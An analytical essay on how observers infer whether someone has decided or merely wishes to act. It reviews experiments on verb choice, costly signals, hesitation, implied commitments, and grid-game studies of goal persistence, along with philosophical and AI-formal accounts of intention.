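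The reviewer's idea fits well with the second of Malle and Knobe's checks. A person who plans against her own wish must have found something that she wants more. Readers can easily imagine what that might be for Lucy, such as getting to work on time. The sentences about Henry don't suggest a competing motive, and a reader who can't think of one may decide that the sentences don't make sense together. One way to check this would be to compare the answers for pairs with and without an obvious competing motive.

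Some of the "yes" answers for two plans also came from people who added details that made the plans compatible. One participant explained that a man who plans to wake up at eight and at ten could wake briefly at eight, go back to sleep and wake again at ten. This participant's "yes" therefore didn't mean that someone can hold conflicting plans.

The experiment is good evidence that English speakers treat "wants to" and "plans to" differently when activities clash. It is weaker evidence that they regard conflicting intentions as an error. A muddled person could have two incompatible plans. Both sentences would then be true, and the person would be making a mistake. Participants who thought of this should have answered "yes". Those who answered "no" may have meant that nobody could have both plans, or only that nobody could carry out both.

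Harner and Khemlani also did not test two conflicting wants, which Malle and Knobe's example of the talk and the run would require. Their theory has some trouble with such cases because a single imagined possibility can't contain a contradiction. They discuss Opal, who wants to run the Boston marathon and also doesn't want to. They suggest that a listener might trace the two attitudes to separate goals, such as visiting Boston and being lazy, or imagine two possibilities side by side. Participants would probably find Opal no harder to understand than a person with two incompatible plans, but the experiment did not compare them.

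### Arguing with a wish

Malle and Knobe also use the reasoning criterion to predict that people will argue more readily with a woman's decision to date her secretary than with her urge to do so, because intentions result from reasoning and desires usually don't.

Later experiments cast some doubt on the half of the prediction that concerns desires. In *Reason-Based Constraint in Theory of Mind*, Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues (2021) asked 939 adults how easily a character could come to desire something bad for him, such as getting caught in a severe storm. He could either think about what would happen or take a pill that made him forget a relevant fact, such as the condition of his ship. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated thinking 4.05 on average and the pill 3.32. They also rated thinking lower when the outcome was very bad (3.86) than when it was only bad (4.24). Participants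 evidently thought that reasons can influence desires.

The group's 2024 paper gives clearer results, from an experiment with 726 participants. Some of them read about a character with foolish priorities, such as a captain who cares more about a fast delivery than about his own safety. They mostly agreed that the character could come to have the sensible desire if he stopped to think (5.89 out of 7), and tended to deny that he could keep the foolish one (3.30). If he refused to think, they considered him somewhat more able to keep his foolish desire (4.15) than to change it (3.64).

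That doesn't refute Malle and Knobe. Caring more about speed than safety is a priority, and people may expect priorities to respond to reasons in a way that an urge to date one's secretary would not. The captain also thinks alone, with nobody arguing against him. Most importantly, Cusimano and colleagues didn't ask how far thinking would change an *intention* to sail into the storm, so their ratings can't show whether participants consider intentions more open to argument than desires.

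Researchers could test this directly by asking people to talk someone out of either a decision or an urge to do the same thing, then counting how often they gave reasons and how often they tried something else. The prediction about incoherence would be easier to test. Participants could read that the woman either wants or intends to do both the talk and the run at three o'clock, then say whether she is making a mistake.

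## Signs of commitment in what people do and say

A woman may think for months about moving abroad and still be unsure. She may even conclude that the move has many advantages and not decide to go. An observer who knows only that she has been reasoning needs more evidence to tell whether she has decided, so Malle and Knobe add their third criterion, commitment.

In their example, a woman wonders whether to order a hamburger or a slice of pizza and settles on the hamburger. When the waiter comes, she simply orders it. She is committed in their sense, although she has promised nothing to anyone, not even herself.

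Observers can't see that someone regards a question as closed, so they have to infer it. Malle and Knobe name three signs of it. One is early investment, such as buying a concert ticket in advance. Another is accepting the loss of alternatives, which is clearest when one comes up and the agent turns it down. The third is inviting sanctions for failure, as people do when they announce an intention in public and would lose credibility by dropping it. Someone committed to staying with a partner might show all three by making joint purchases, not dating anyone else, and introducing the partner to friends and family.

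### The move to Europe and the missing tickets

The evidence again comes from a written task, in which the 206 undergraduates chose verbs to complete three versions of "I know she _____ to move to Europe". When the speaker added "she's already given notice", 84 percent chose an intention verb. When the speaker added only "next year", 41 percent did. When the speaker added "some day" and called the move her childhood dream, 15 percent did.

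Malle and Knobe count the woman's resignation notice as a sign that she has given up alternatives, presumably because she is leaving her job. The result fits their hypothesis, but the sentences differ in other ways too. "Childhood dream" nearly names a desire, which may be why 55 percent of the students chose "hope" for that version.

The other sample of 109 students completed two sentences about Thai restaurants, and the difference was even larger. In one, Sheila "_____" to go to the Thai restaurant on 29th Street, and the speaker tells the listener to look for her there. For this sentence, 96 percent chose an intention verb, mostly "decided". In the other, Sarah "_____" to go to a Thai restaurant "perhaps, or pretty much any Asian cuisine", and only 7 percent chose an intention verb. Neither sentence contains any of the three signs, though. Students learn that Sheila is settled from the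 speaker's confidence about where she will be, a conclusion Lisa would have to reach for herself. The verbs for Sheila were also in the past tense, while those for Sarah were in the present.

In another pair, a teacher talks about returning papers tomorrow. When the teacher began with "Seriously", 80 percent of students chose an intention verb, compared with 47 percent when the teacher was not sure it was going to work. This doubt is about success, and almost half of the students seem to have allowed that a teacher could firmly decide to return the papers and still worry about finishing the marking.

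The concert sentence, "He likes U2, but I doubt he _____ to go to the concert", is hard to interpret. The speaker's reason is that he hasn't bought tickets yet, and 83 percent of students chose an intention verb. In the other sentences, a high percentage means that students credited the person with an intention, but here they completed a statement *doubting* that he has one. Malle and Knobe think students inferred from the missing tickets that he didn't intend to go, and they may be right. But the speaker has already granted that he likes the band, so "I doubt he wants to go" would sound odd whatever came next, and a student could have chosen "plans" without reading as far as the tickets. A version in which he *has* bought tickets, and the speaker is sure that he "_____" to go, would be easier to interpret.

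That leaves the notice as the only clear test of any of the three signs. None of the sentences involves sanctions.

### The full procedure

Malle and Knobe arrange their criteria in a fixed order. The observer first checks the content of the attitude, then whether reasoning led to it, and then commitment. If the attitude fails a check, she classifies it as a desire and stops.

An observer who strongly expects an intention may also take a shortcut and look for commitment straight away. If the agent is committed to an action, the agent's attitude must be about an action, and reasoning probably led to it.

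The word "probably" matters because the full procedure and the shortcut can give different answers. Suppose a woman sees a poster of Lisbon and, without thinking about it, buys a nonrefundable one-way ticket. Her attitude is a desire by the full procedure, since no reasoning led to it, but a decision by the shortcut. The second answer seems more natural, which suggests that observers treat reasoning as a clue to a decision but don't require it.

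Malle and Knobe suggest that observers might take the steps in this order, but they did not test it. Their students saw each sentence all at once and filled in a verb, so the answers can't show what the students considered first. An experimenter could instead hide the facts about an agent behind buttons and record which ones people open and when they stop.

The earlier experiments also did not test whether all three criteria are necessary. Such a test would need stories in which an attitude clearly meets two criteria and clearly fails the third. The childhood dream story nearly provides this for commitment, since moving would be the woman's own act, but students learn nothing about her reasoning. The story of the woman with the ticket to Lisbon would be suitable for testing the reasoning criterion. Later experiments, such as those by Buckwalter and colleagues on impossible actions, also varied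 one feature at a time and did not examine the sequence.

Malle and Knobe cite the fall from 84 to 41 to 15 percent in the sentences about Europe as initial evidence that observers see commitment as a matter of degree. But each student chose one verb, and each figure is a share of students. The 41 percent could mean that most students saw the woman as half committed, or that some were sure she had decided and the rest were sure she hadn't. Asking each person *how* committed she seemed would distinguish these possibilities.

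### Lisa and the jeweller

The procedure gives one of two answers, desire or intention, but Lisa may only be able to estimate how likely it is that Brian has decided. Some invented numbers illustrate how she could use the signs to make this estimate.

Suppose that she starts with a probability of 0.30 that he has decided to propose. She then learns that he has been talking to friends about it. She thinks he would do this with probability 0.8 if he had decided and 0.6 if he only wished to. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her a new probability:

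(0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 0.36

So the talks hardly change her mind. Then a jeweller lets slip that Brian has paid a deposit on a ring. Lisa thinks he would have done so by now with probability 0.4 if he had decided, but only 0.02 if he had not:

(0.36 × 0.4) / (0.36 × 0.4 + 0.64 × 0.02) ≈ 0.92

The difference lies in the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the agent has decided than if he only wishes. For the talks it is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3, and for the deposit it is 0.4 / 0.02, or 20. Although Brian would probably not have paid a deposit yet if he had decided, the deposit is strong evidence because he almost certainly would not have paid one if he only wished.

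For the same reason, Lisa would learn much less from the absence of a deposit. Her probability would fall from 0.36 to about 0.26, because many men who have decided to propose haven't been to a jeweller yet. The same goes for the U2 fan, who might have decided to go to the concert before tickets went on sale.

These results depend heavily on the 0.02 probability that an undecided man would pay a deposit. If the jeweller gives refunds, he might pay one just to keep the ring available. Raising the 0.02 to 0.1 would leave Lisa about 0.7 confident that Brian has decided. The calculation also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether Brian has decided. If a friend pressed him to go to the jeweller after one of their talks, Lisa would be partly counting the same evidence twice.

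### Why costs make an act informative

Signalling theory, which economists developed and political scientists adapted to relations between states, explains why people who are undecided would seldom pay such a deposit. A state that threatens war wants its opponent to believe the threat whether or not it would fight, so the threat alone is weak evidence that it would. But if the state also does something that would be too great a sacrifice for a state unwilling to fight, the opponent has a reason to believe it.

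Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for leaders to show commitment. They can *sink costs* by doing something expensive from the start, such as mobilizing troops. Or they can *tie their hands* by setting up a penalty that they will face only if they back down, as when a leader makes a public threat and would face anger at home for abandoning it. The early investments that Malle and Knobe describe resemble sunk costs, and publicly announcing an intention ties the speaker's hands.

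In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff in equilibrium with either kind of signal, meaning they never send one and then fail to respond to a challenge. Fearon acknowledges that real leaders don't always fit this pattern. One reason may be that real acts combine both kinds of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilization costs money whatever happens and also raises the chance of winning a war. In a model that includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible.

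Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two kinds of cost. The signaller incurs *instalment costs* in the future whether or not they follow through, like the cost of maintaining a military base abroad. The signaller incurs *reducible costs* now but can offset them by following through. Quek's everyday examples include packing one's bags before threatening to move out, and taking graduate courses as an undergraduate to show one is serious about a PhD.

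Most investments Lisa might discover are reducible in this sense. The deposit buys Brian something he needs if he proposes and is wasted if he doesn't. It is evidence that he will propose, both because someone who doubted he would go through with it would be reluctant to pay and because proposing costs him less once he has paid.

Quek tested how people read the four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Everyone read that Country X threatens Country Z with war unless Z withdraws from a disputed territory. Each participant learned about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

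| Size of the cost | Sunk | Tied hands | Instalment | Reducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.42 | 4.45 | 4.00 | 3.11 |
| 2 | 2.99 | 4.18 | 3.85 | 4.04 |
| 10 | 4.27 | 4.91 | 4.35 | 4.95 |

High costs made the threat more credible than a threat with no cost, though for instalment costs the difference could have been due to chance. Low costs made the threat more credible only if they were reducible. For the other three kinds of cost, credibility ratings were slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at 0, but these differences could also have been due to chance. Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may look like a lack of resolve. Participants knew the range of possible costs, so they could see that X might have accepted a much higher one.

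These results call for caution because a threat with a cost of zero is the same threat in all four experiments, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 (top row of the table). That gap must come mostly from the wording, and it is larger than the effect of raising the cost from 0 to 10 for three of the four kinds. The experiments also concern states, and participants read the costs in a single sentence, so they did not have to notice them for themselves.

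People may ignore costly signals even when they are informative. In earlier experiments that Quek describes, participants played a game for real stakes. Players whom the experimenter had given a strong reason to fight were more likely to sink costs, so sinking costs was evidence of resolve. But their opponents gave way equally often whether or not they had seen the signal.

A larger cost isn't always better evidence. In *The role of costly commitment signals in assorting cooperators during intergroup conflict*, Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki (2023) had Americans play a game in which four people could each put money into a common pot. The researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally, so a player could do well by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in. Before the game, players could join either a group whose members destroyed part of their own money to show they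 were willing to contribute, or a group that didn't require this.

In the first of the four studies, with 337 participants, an estimated 42 percent of cooperative players chose the group that required the sacrifice, compared with 26 percent of selfish ones. Seeing someone make the sacrifice was therefore evidence that they were cooperative, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. But when the sacrifice was 15 percent of the player's money instead of 2.5 percent, the figures were 38 and 33 percent, and the researchers found no reliable difference. Theory had led them to expect the opposite. An expensive act is informative only if it deters uncommitted people more than committed ones, and making it more expensive does not guarantee this.

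Signalling theory also leaves a gap that matters for Lisa. In these models, a costly signal reveals *resolve*, or how much the signaller cares about the outcome. But someone can care a great deal without having decided. A man who longs to marry might put down a deposit in a hopeful mood. Lisa's figure of 0.02 assumes that this is rare. It is a further question whether anything in behaviour, such as persistence after setbacks, separates a decision from a very strong desire.

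Brian may also not be signalling at all. If he paid the deposit in secret, he had no reason to mislead Lisa by paying it, as he might with an act staged for her to see.

### When people believe an avowal

An agent gives up nothing by making an avowal, a statement of what it wants or intends, but people often believe it anyway. In Quek's experiment on sunk costs, 54 percent of participants found a threat credible even when it cost the side making it nothing. Most students in Malle and Knobe's study likewise chose an intention verb for a teacher who said "Seriously", a word any teacher could use.

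An avowal may be credible partly because the speaker could have to answer for it later. If Brian tells all his friends that he is going to propose and then doesn't, he will have to explain why. If he writes the same sentence in his diary, he can drop the plan without anyone knowing, but he probably isn't trying to impress anyone there. The two avowals are therefore credible for different reasons, and Lisa would do well to ask in each case what Brian would lose by being insincere.

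Observers also pay attention to how quickly someone answers. In *Slow Lies*, Ziano and Wang (2020) ran 14 experiments with 7,565 participants, using recordings, videos and written scenarios that ranged from small talk to police interrogations. People judged slower answers to be less sincere, apparently because they thought the speaker was suppressing a truthful thought and making up another answer. The effect was smaller if the delay could be due to mental effort, or if the answer was socially undesirable, since few people would invent something that makes them look bad. Telling participants to ignore the speed also reduced the effect.

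Kohtz and Niebuhr (2017), in *How Long is Too Long?*, played 28 German listeners a request followed by a pause and an affirmative answer. The longer the pause, the less willing the person answering seemed, particularly once it exceeded 600 milliseconds. This replicated an earlier finding for American English.

Listeners have some reason to expect a refusal after a long pause. *The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) analysed 195 responses in recorded telephone calls and found that replies such as rejections outnumbered replies such as acceptances after a gap of about 700 milliseconds. With shorter gaps, the timing of the most common cases did not differ systematically. A delayed "yes" is still a "yes", though, and the study did not follow people to see whether those who hesitated were less likely to do what they had agreed to.

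### Relying on someone who has promised nothing

People sometimes hold an agent to a course of action the agent has said little or nothing about. In *Perceiving commitments*, Bonalumi, Michael and Heintz proposed that people see one person as committed to another if she has led the other to rely on her and both know it, even if she made no promise.

In one study, 364 participants read about Beth and Ashley, who argue about when to leave for the seaside. Ashley insists on picking Beth up at seven, and Beth insists on nine. Later that evening, Beth changes her mind and writes that she will be ready at seven. In one version, Ashley replies that she will come then. In another, Ashley doesn't reply, but Beth's app shows that Ashley has read the message. In the third, Ashley never receives it. In all three versions, Ashley turns off her alarm and arrives at nine.

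Participants judged Ashley's behaviour far more harshly if she had received the message, and her reply made no significant difference. They also said they would be more upset with her and less keen on another trip. The second study, with 123 participants, repeated the main result with two colleagues and an emailed request to bring some data to a workshop. The third, with only 81 participants, was inconclusive, and the researchers suspect that many did not understand what the characters knew. A fourth, with 238 participants, used a new story told in photographs, with eye contact in place of a read receipt. Participants again blamed the person more when both characters knew about the reliance, whether or not she had acknowledged it aloud.

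The results are good evidence that people will blame someone who lets another person down without having promised anything. It is less clear that they perceived a *commitment*. In the comparison versions, the person who fails to act doesn't know that anyone is relying on her, and participants may have blamed her less for that reason alone. In the first story, Ashley had also told Beth that she would come at seven, so her silence followed an explicit statement of what she intended to do.

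Bonalumi and colleagues mainly asked how wrongly the person had behaved, not what she had intended. Beth would still have a complaint if Ashley had read the message, thought "we'll see", and gone to sleep without deciding anything. Similarly, if Brian knew that Lisa's parents had booked flights for an engagement party and said nothing, they could fairly feel that he owed them a proposal or a warning, but his silence would not prove that he had made up his mind.

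Participants' reluctance to travel with Ashley again is a sanction of the kind Malle and Knobe have in mind. If Brian expects such sanctions and still lets people rely on him to do something, he makes it harder for himself to back out, which is some indirect evidence that he means to do it. The evidence is weaker if he is only avoiding an awkward conversation.

### What observers infer from hesitation

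Observers can also learn about someone's preferences from how long a choice took. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, give the example of a friend who immediately chooses a movie over hiking but hesitates before choosing a movie over a museum. An observer can guess from her hesitation that she likes museums more than hiking.

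Their explanation uses the drift diffusion model, a standard account of how people choose between two options. The chooser accumulates noisy evidence about which option she likes better, and she chooses when the total reaches a threshold. On average, the evidence grows at the rate

μ = β(u₁ − u₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are how much she likes each option and β is her sensitivity to the difference. If she likes one option much more, she usually reaches the threshold quickly. An observer can apply Bayes' rule to this model in reverse. A fast choice is quite probable if the preference is strong and improbable if it is weak, so a fast choice is evidence of a strong preference.

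Gates and colleagues tested this with videos. The 415 participants saw someone look at two bowls and reach into one of them after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds, then rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strong preference). The rating fell by about 2.9 points per extra second, from roughly 36 after three seconds to 19 after nine. About one in ten participants ignored the time and always gave the highest rating. In further experiments, participants took into account whether the chooser was being careless or cautious. The model predicts this because a quick choice is weaker evidence of preference when the person is careless.

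In a study by Sophie Bavard and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *Decision speed a new window into hidden social preferences*, 16 people repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger, and 46 others tried to work out how selfish or generous they were. According to Scimex's *We can guess the choices of others*, observers who knew the options and the decision times could often infer a person's preferences without seeing the choices.

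These experiments are about how much someone prefers one thing to another, which is a matter of desire. The person in the video has obviously decided by the time their hand is in the bowl. But hesitation may also affect how settled a decision seems. In *Decision time as information in judgment and choice*, people took a slow decision as a sign of doubt. Decision time influenced whom they wanted to work and negotiate with, even when following this preference left them worse off. If Brian proposes after a long silence, Lisa might reasonably wonder whether he will reconsider.

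This creates some tension with Malle and Knobe's second criterion. Evidence that an agent has reasoned about an action is supposed to make an intention more likely, yet a lot of reasoning can also look like doubt. Part of the answer is that people judge speed relative to the choice. The Harvard Gazette's *From decisive to dithering* (2014) reports research in which observers thought better of a decision, and of the person making it, when the amount of thought seemed appropriate to the choice. Similarly, in the two experiments in *How Long Should That Take?*, with 200 participants in total, observers expected a given choice to take a certain amount of time and drew their conclusions from departures from that expectation.

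The months Brian has spent talking and writing in his diary are therefore ambiguous to Lisa. Most people would expect him to take his time deciding whether to marry, so his slowness may be weaker evidence of doubt than a minute's hesitation over a dinner invitation would be.

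## Whether decisions show in behaviour differently from strong desires

Suppose the jeweller goes bankrupt, Brian loses his deposit, and he immediately pays a deposit to another jeweller. This doesn't prove to Lisa that he has decided to propose, because a man who wanted to marry her more than anything else might do the same without having decided. Some philosophers hold that an intention is just a desire stronger than any competing desire, combined with a belief about how to satisfy it. If they are right, there may be no sign in Brian's behaviour that would let Lisa tell a decision from a desire this strong.

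### A decision as the winning desire

Donald Davidson gave an account of this kind in 1963 and Robert Audi in 1973, and Sinhababu defends a similar one. On Sinhababu's account, a person intends something if three conditions hold. She desires it. She believes that a certain situation will arise and that some behaviour of hers would then make the desired thing more likely. And if she came to believe that the situation had arrived, the desire and belief would make her start to act without further reasoning about what to do.

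The force of a desire paired with a belief about how to satisfy it is the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the behaviour would raise the chance of satisfying it. For someone to intend to act, this force has to be greater than that of any desire against acting. So Brian intends to become engaged if he wants to be, expects a quiet moment at the birthday dinner, thinks that proposing then would help, and would simply propose when the moment came.

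Bratman objects that even a person's strongest desire may leave him still deliberating when the time comes to act. Sinhababu replies that this is a problem for a desire on its own, while a desire paired with the right belief moves people to act. But this reply relies on his third condition, that the person would act without further reasoning. Someone who meets that condition no longer treats the question as open, which is much of what Bratman means by being settled. So the two philosophers disagree more about what settles a person who has decided than about whether that person is settled.

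Bratman's other main objection is that intentions resist reconsideration. Sinhababu answers that people seldom reconsider any mental state, even a belief, unless something prompts them to, so this resistance needs no special explanation. He finds it more interesting that people rarely form an intention that conflicts with one they already have, which he explains by their beliefs about the future. If Mike intends to be in the library at noon, he normally believes that he will be there, so he can't seriously plan to be at a concert then. Sinhababu adds that the belief has this effect even without the intention. If at eight in the morning Mike has no wish to visit the library, but expects that by noon he will intend to go and will go, he still won't make other plans for noon.

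As for reasoning about means, Sinhababu says that people's desires already direct their attention to whatever would satisfy those desires. Someone may know every fact he needs to get into his house without a key but put those facts together only once he is locked out and wants to get in.

Sinhababu also thinks he can explain better than Bratman why some decisions are less stable than others. On his view, a decision is as stable as the desire it consists of. In his example, Susie has decided to leave Robert, who steals her money to buy cocaine. She knows exactly how he will plead with her, but she changes her mind when he grins at her. She has learned nothing new, but seeing him has strengthened her desire to stay.

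In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum also wants to give intentions a smaller role, but in theories of practical rationality, where he would give the main role back to actions.

The dispute matters to an observer mainly when circumstances change. If a decision is only a person's strongest current desire, she should switch when she notices that another option has become slightly better. If a decision has some stability of its own, she will sometimes keep to her original choice.

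### Goals that an agent keeps

In 1990, two researchers in artificial intelligence made this stability part of a formal definition. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, specified how an agent is committed to a goal by stating when it can drop the goal. An agent has what they call a persistent goal if:

- it believes that something is not yet so;
- it has the goal that this be so later;
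- it will keep the goal until it believes either that it has achieved it or that it never can.

Cohen and Levesque define an intention to do something as, roughly, a persistent goal of having done it. Sinhababu also builds intentions out of simpler states, but he doesn't require the agent to keep the goal over time.

An agent that followed this rule strictly would be a fanatic. If Brian had a persistent goal of proposing to Lisa, he would keep it even after falling out of love with her, because he would know that he hadn't proposed yet and still could. Cohen and Levesque therefore also define a weaker commitment, which Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call "relativized". It also lets the agent drop the goal if it comes to believe that some specified condition holds. If Brian's goal depended on his loving Lisa, he could give it up once he stopped.

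This makes the agent more sensible but the definition less useful to an observer. Unless Lisa knows what Brian's goal depends on, almost any change of course is compatible with his having been committed. And if he is prepared to drop the goal whenever something better turns up, he will behave just like someone who never committed to it.

Munindar Singh found further problems, which Creel (2005) tries to fix in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*. One is that an agent who has just done something cannot intend to do it again straight away, because a persistent goal must concern something the agent believes is not yet true. Another is that, by Cohen and Levesque's theorem, persistent goals would eventually come true even if the agent never tried to achieve them. An observer can see only whether an agent is working towards a goal, which is different from whether the agent still has it.

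An agent that has decided to do something may also start late. In *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) describe a household robot called Bobby, which at first drops each task as soon as somebody gives it another. After a software update, Bobby keeps its commitments but puts off each one until the last moment, so it reaches the grocery store minutes after closing time. Someone watching it that afternoon might have concluded that it did not intend to shop.

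Given this definition, an observer can test for a decision by watching what the agent does when its goal is still possible but another has become more attractive. This is a better test than waiting for the agent to start.

### A push towards the other restaurant

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, created this situation in a computer game. The idea comes from Buridan's ass, a philosophical paradox in which a donkey starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Their experiments record what people do, whereas most research on how wishes differ from decisions looks at which words people choose.

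In the first experiment, 50 students at Zhejiang University used the arrow keys to move a hungry figure around a 15 by 15 grid. They had to reach either of two restaurants, equally far from the start, in as few steps as possible. The instructions didn't mention intentions or commitment, but they did warn that the figure had a 10 percent chance of drifting to a neighbouring square at every step.

For nine rounds the drifts were random. In the tenth, the researchers waited for the first step that took the figure towards one restaurant and away from the other, then pushed it one square in the opposite direction. The two restaurants had been equally far away until that step, so the push left the player's chosen restaurant two steps farther away than the other. Nobody reported noticing anything unusual about this round.

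The researchers ran the same task on a desire-driven agent, which they modelled as a Markov decision process. This is a standard way to calculate good sequences of actions. For each square, the program works out how much total reward it can expect after each possible move, and then picks a move with a probability that depends on this value:

P(move) ∝ exp(β × value of the move)

The number β sets how reliably the program picks the best move. Lowering β leads to more mistakes, without biasing them towards either restaurant. The program keeps no record of where it was heading, so after a push it compares the restaurants again from its new position.

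After the staged push, 35 of the 50 students still went to the restaurant they had first headed for, while the program did so in none of its 50 runs. Some of the random drifts in earlier rounds had a similar effect. When a drift left the first restaurant farther away than the other, students kept to it in 12 of 14 cases and the program in none of 10. When a drift left the two restaurants equally far away, students kept to their first choice in 30 of 41 cases and the program in 26 of 52.

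In most of the earlier rounds, however, the first restaurant was still closer after a drift. Over those nine rounds, the students reached their first destination 96 percent of the time and the program 92 percent. So carrying on after a setback is hardly evidence of commitment if the original goal is still the best one. If Brian wants to marry Lisa more than anything else, he will pay a second deposit whether or not he has decided to marry her.

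Students who took more steps before showing which restaurant they had chosen were more likely to stick with it. Cheng and colleagues think longer deliberation strengthens commitment, but they didn't control how long anyone deliberated, so the explanation may instead be that some people are both slow to choose and reluctant to change.

Persisting also took only two more key presses, and every student received the same bonus, although they had expected it to depend on efficiency. Even so, 15 of the 50 switched restaurants. The researchers suggest that these students may have made a mistake, had a weak will, or sensibly made a new plan.

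### Choosing a path that leaves no choice

Persistence shows how people respond once the situation has changed. Cheng and colleagues also tested whether people limit their own options in advance, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast before sailing past the Sirens. Bratman thought such self-binding happens only in special cases.

Barriers on the grid formed crossroads where one path led to only one destination and the other kept both within reach. The paths were equally short, so a desire-driven agent should have no preference, and the program showed none. Twenty students played 288 rounds and reached the crossroads after zero to six steps. In a preregistered replication, 31 people recruited online played a shorter version. The table gives the estimated share of choices for the path that led to only one destination.

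| Steps before the crossroads | Students | Online players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 34% |
| 1 | 44% | not tested |
| 2 | 65% | not tested |
| 4 | 86% | 64% |
| 6 | 80% | not tested |

After a few steps, players preferred the path that ruled out the other destination. When they started at the crossroads, the online players preferred the path that kept both destinations possible. The students also leaned towards that path after zero or one step, but this could have been due to chance.

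As a control in the online experiment, another 30 people saw the same barriers, but with both destinations moved slightly so that each path led to either of them. These players chose the two paths about equally often, whether they reached the crossroads at once or after four steps. The preference therefore depended on where the paths led, not on the shape of the map.

The students also played a final round with a staged push, which this time left the two destinations equally far away. Nineteen of the 20 students kept to their first choice, compared with 11 of 20 runs of the program.

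In the last experiment, 20 students played a game like Pac-Man with two dots on the screen. Whenever a player ate one, a new dot appeared elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues expected players to choose the remaining dot as their next target while still heading for the first, much as someone can decide to visit Paris next summer without having planned next week.

The students preferred the older dot. When both dots were equally far away, the odds of choosing the older one were about 1.34 to 1, a probability of roughly 57 percent. They also set off towards it sooner, after 353 milliseconds compared with 405 for the new one. They still chose the older dot 17 percent of the time when it was five steps farther away, but chose the new dot only 4 percent of the time when it was farther by the same distance.

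This result is the least convincing of the three. A player has to notice a new dot before going to it, so someone who had planned nothing might still start more quickly towards the older dot, which they had already seen. The effect was also small. In the fitted model, being the older dot had about the same effect as being 0.8 of a step closer.

### Playing next to someone else

*Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, a 2025 follow-up by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, repeated the game with the staged push in four settings, with 50 people in each. Of those who played alone in a private room, 56 percent kept to their first destination, compared with 70 percent in the original experiment and zero percent for the program.

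In the second setting, participants believed the moves on their screen were another participant's, but a desire-driven program was making them, and 88 percent of participants persisted. When the other player was a real person, 92 percent persisted. In the last setting, participants played by themselves while someone sat diagonally behind them reading a book, and 86 percent persisted.

The results with a second player are harder to interpret than they look, because participants tended to avoid the other player's destination even though they knew that sharing it would affect neither of them. Participants paired with the program ended up at a different destination from it in 70 percent of rounds, and human pairs separated in 66 percent. A participant who had gone left because the other player was going right therefore had an extra reason not to switch after the push, and some of the persistence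 may have been politeness.

The setting with the reader doesn't have this problem, since nobody else was playing. The reader also didn't seem to distract participants in general, because in the first nine rounds they took almost exactly as few unnecessary steps as people who played alone. But the increase is measured against the low figure for playing alone. Measured against the 70 percent in the original experiment, it would be about half as large and could more easily be due to chance.

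Cheng and colleagues suggest that people first learned to stick to their goals by cooperating with others, and came to treat this as a virtue even in private. If this is right, people may persist more when someone is watching than they would alone. Persistence is therefore slightly stronger evidence of a decision when the agent thinks nobody will find out whether they persisted.

### Could desires alone explain it?

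The program is very simple. It has two desires of equal strength, no memory of its earlier choice, and no dislike of changing its mind. People behave differently from it, but this doesn't show that they have a separate state of intention, because a slightly more complex program with only desires might behave as they do.

Such an agent might find it tiring to switch. Suppose each restaurant is *d* steps away when a player turns towards one of them. After the staged push, the chosen restaurant is *d* + 1 steps away and the other *d* − 1. If changing course feels as costly as *c* extra steps, the player does better to carry on whenever

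d + 1 < (d − 1) + c

which means whenever *c* is greater than 2.

Cheng and colleagues accept that switching goals and making a new plan may both take effort, and they expect this to be part of a full explanation. But they doubt it is the whole explanation, since planning a new route across an empty grid is easy. They also mention a study by Chu and Schulz in which people chose which of two cartoon kittens to help. Although the task involved almost no planning, both adults and young children tended to stick with their first choice even after that kitten became harder to help.

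This answer is only partly convincing. Replanning was easy in the restaurant game, but it would have saved only two key presses, so even a slight reluctance to think again would be enough to explain the result. Reluctance to switch goals, however, only makes sense for an agent that already has one, and the desire-driven program has none. Bratman argues that people settle questions early partly to avoid thinking about them again. The effort of replanning may therefore be a reason people commit to a goal, rather than an alternative explanation for their behaviour.

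Habit could also explain some of the persistence. A player who has just pressed the left arrow may press it again without thinking about restaurants. The researchers don't rule this out for the staged push, but habit poorly explains the result at the crossroads, where the same barriers produced a preference only if one path closed off a destination.

The sunk-cost bias is the tendency to continue something because one has already invested in it. The 2025 paper treats the term as economists' and organizational psychologists' name for commitment they regard as a mistake. The bias doesn't fit the staged push very well, because the steps before the push had brought the player equally close to both restaurants. The player had invested only one failed key press in the chosen restaurant. Nor does the bias explain why anyone would choose a path that leads to only one destination.

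Planning effort might better explain that choice, since it is easier to think about one destination than two. But Cheng and colleagues point out that saving effort should be just as attractive at the start, when the online players preferred to keep both destinations open. Working out which path leads where also takes some thought, and a player who wanted to avoid thinking could just pick a path at random. A rule of choosing a destination at random and sticking to it wouldn't explain the choice either. It would make players persist after a push, but it would give them no reason to avoid the open path, which still lets them reach the destination they have chosen.

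The researchers suggest that people look at their own actions as an outsider would and prefer paths that make their goal clear. They acknowledge that they didn't design the experiments to test this, and their later results provide only mixed support. The person reading in the room made participants more persistent but didn't make them reveal their destination any sooner. However, the later study had no crossroads, so an audience might still affect the choice of path.

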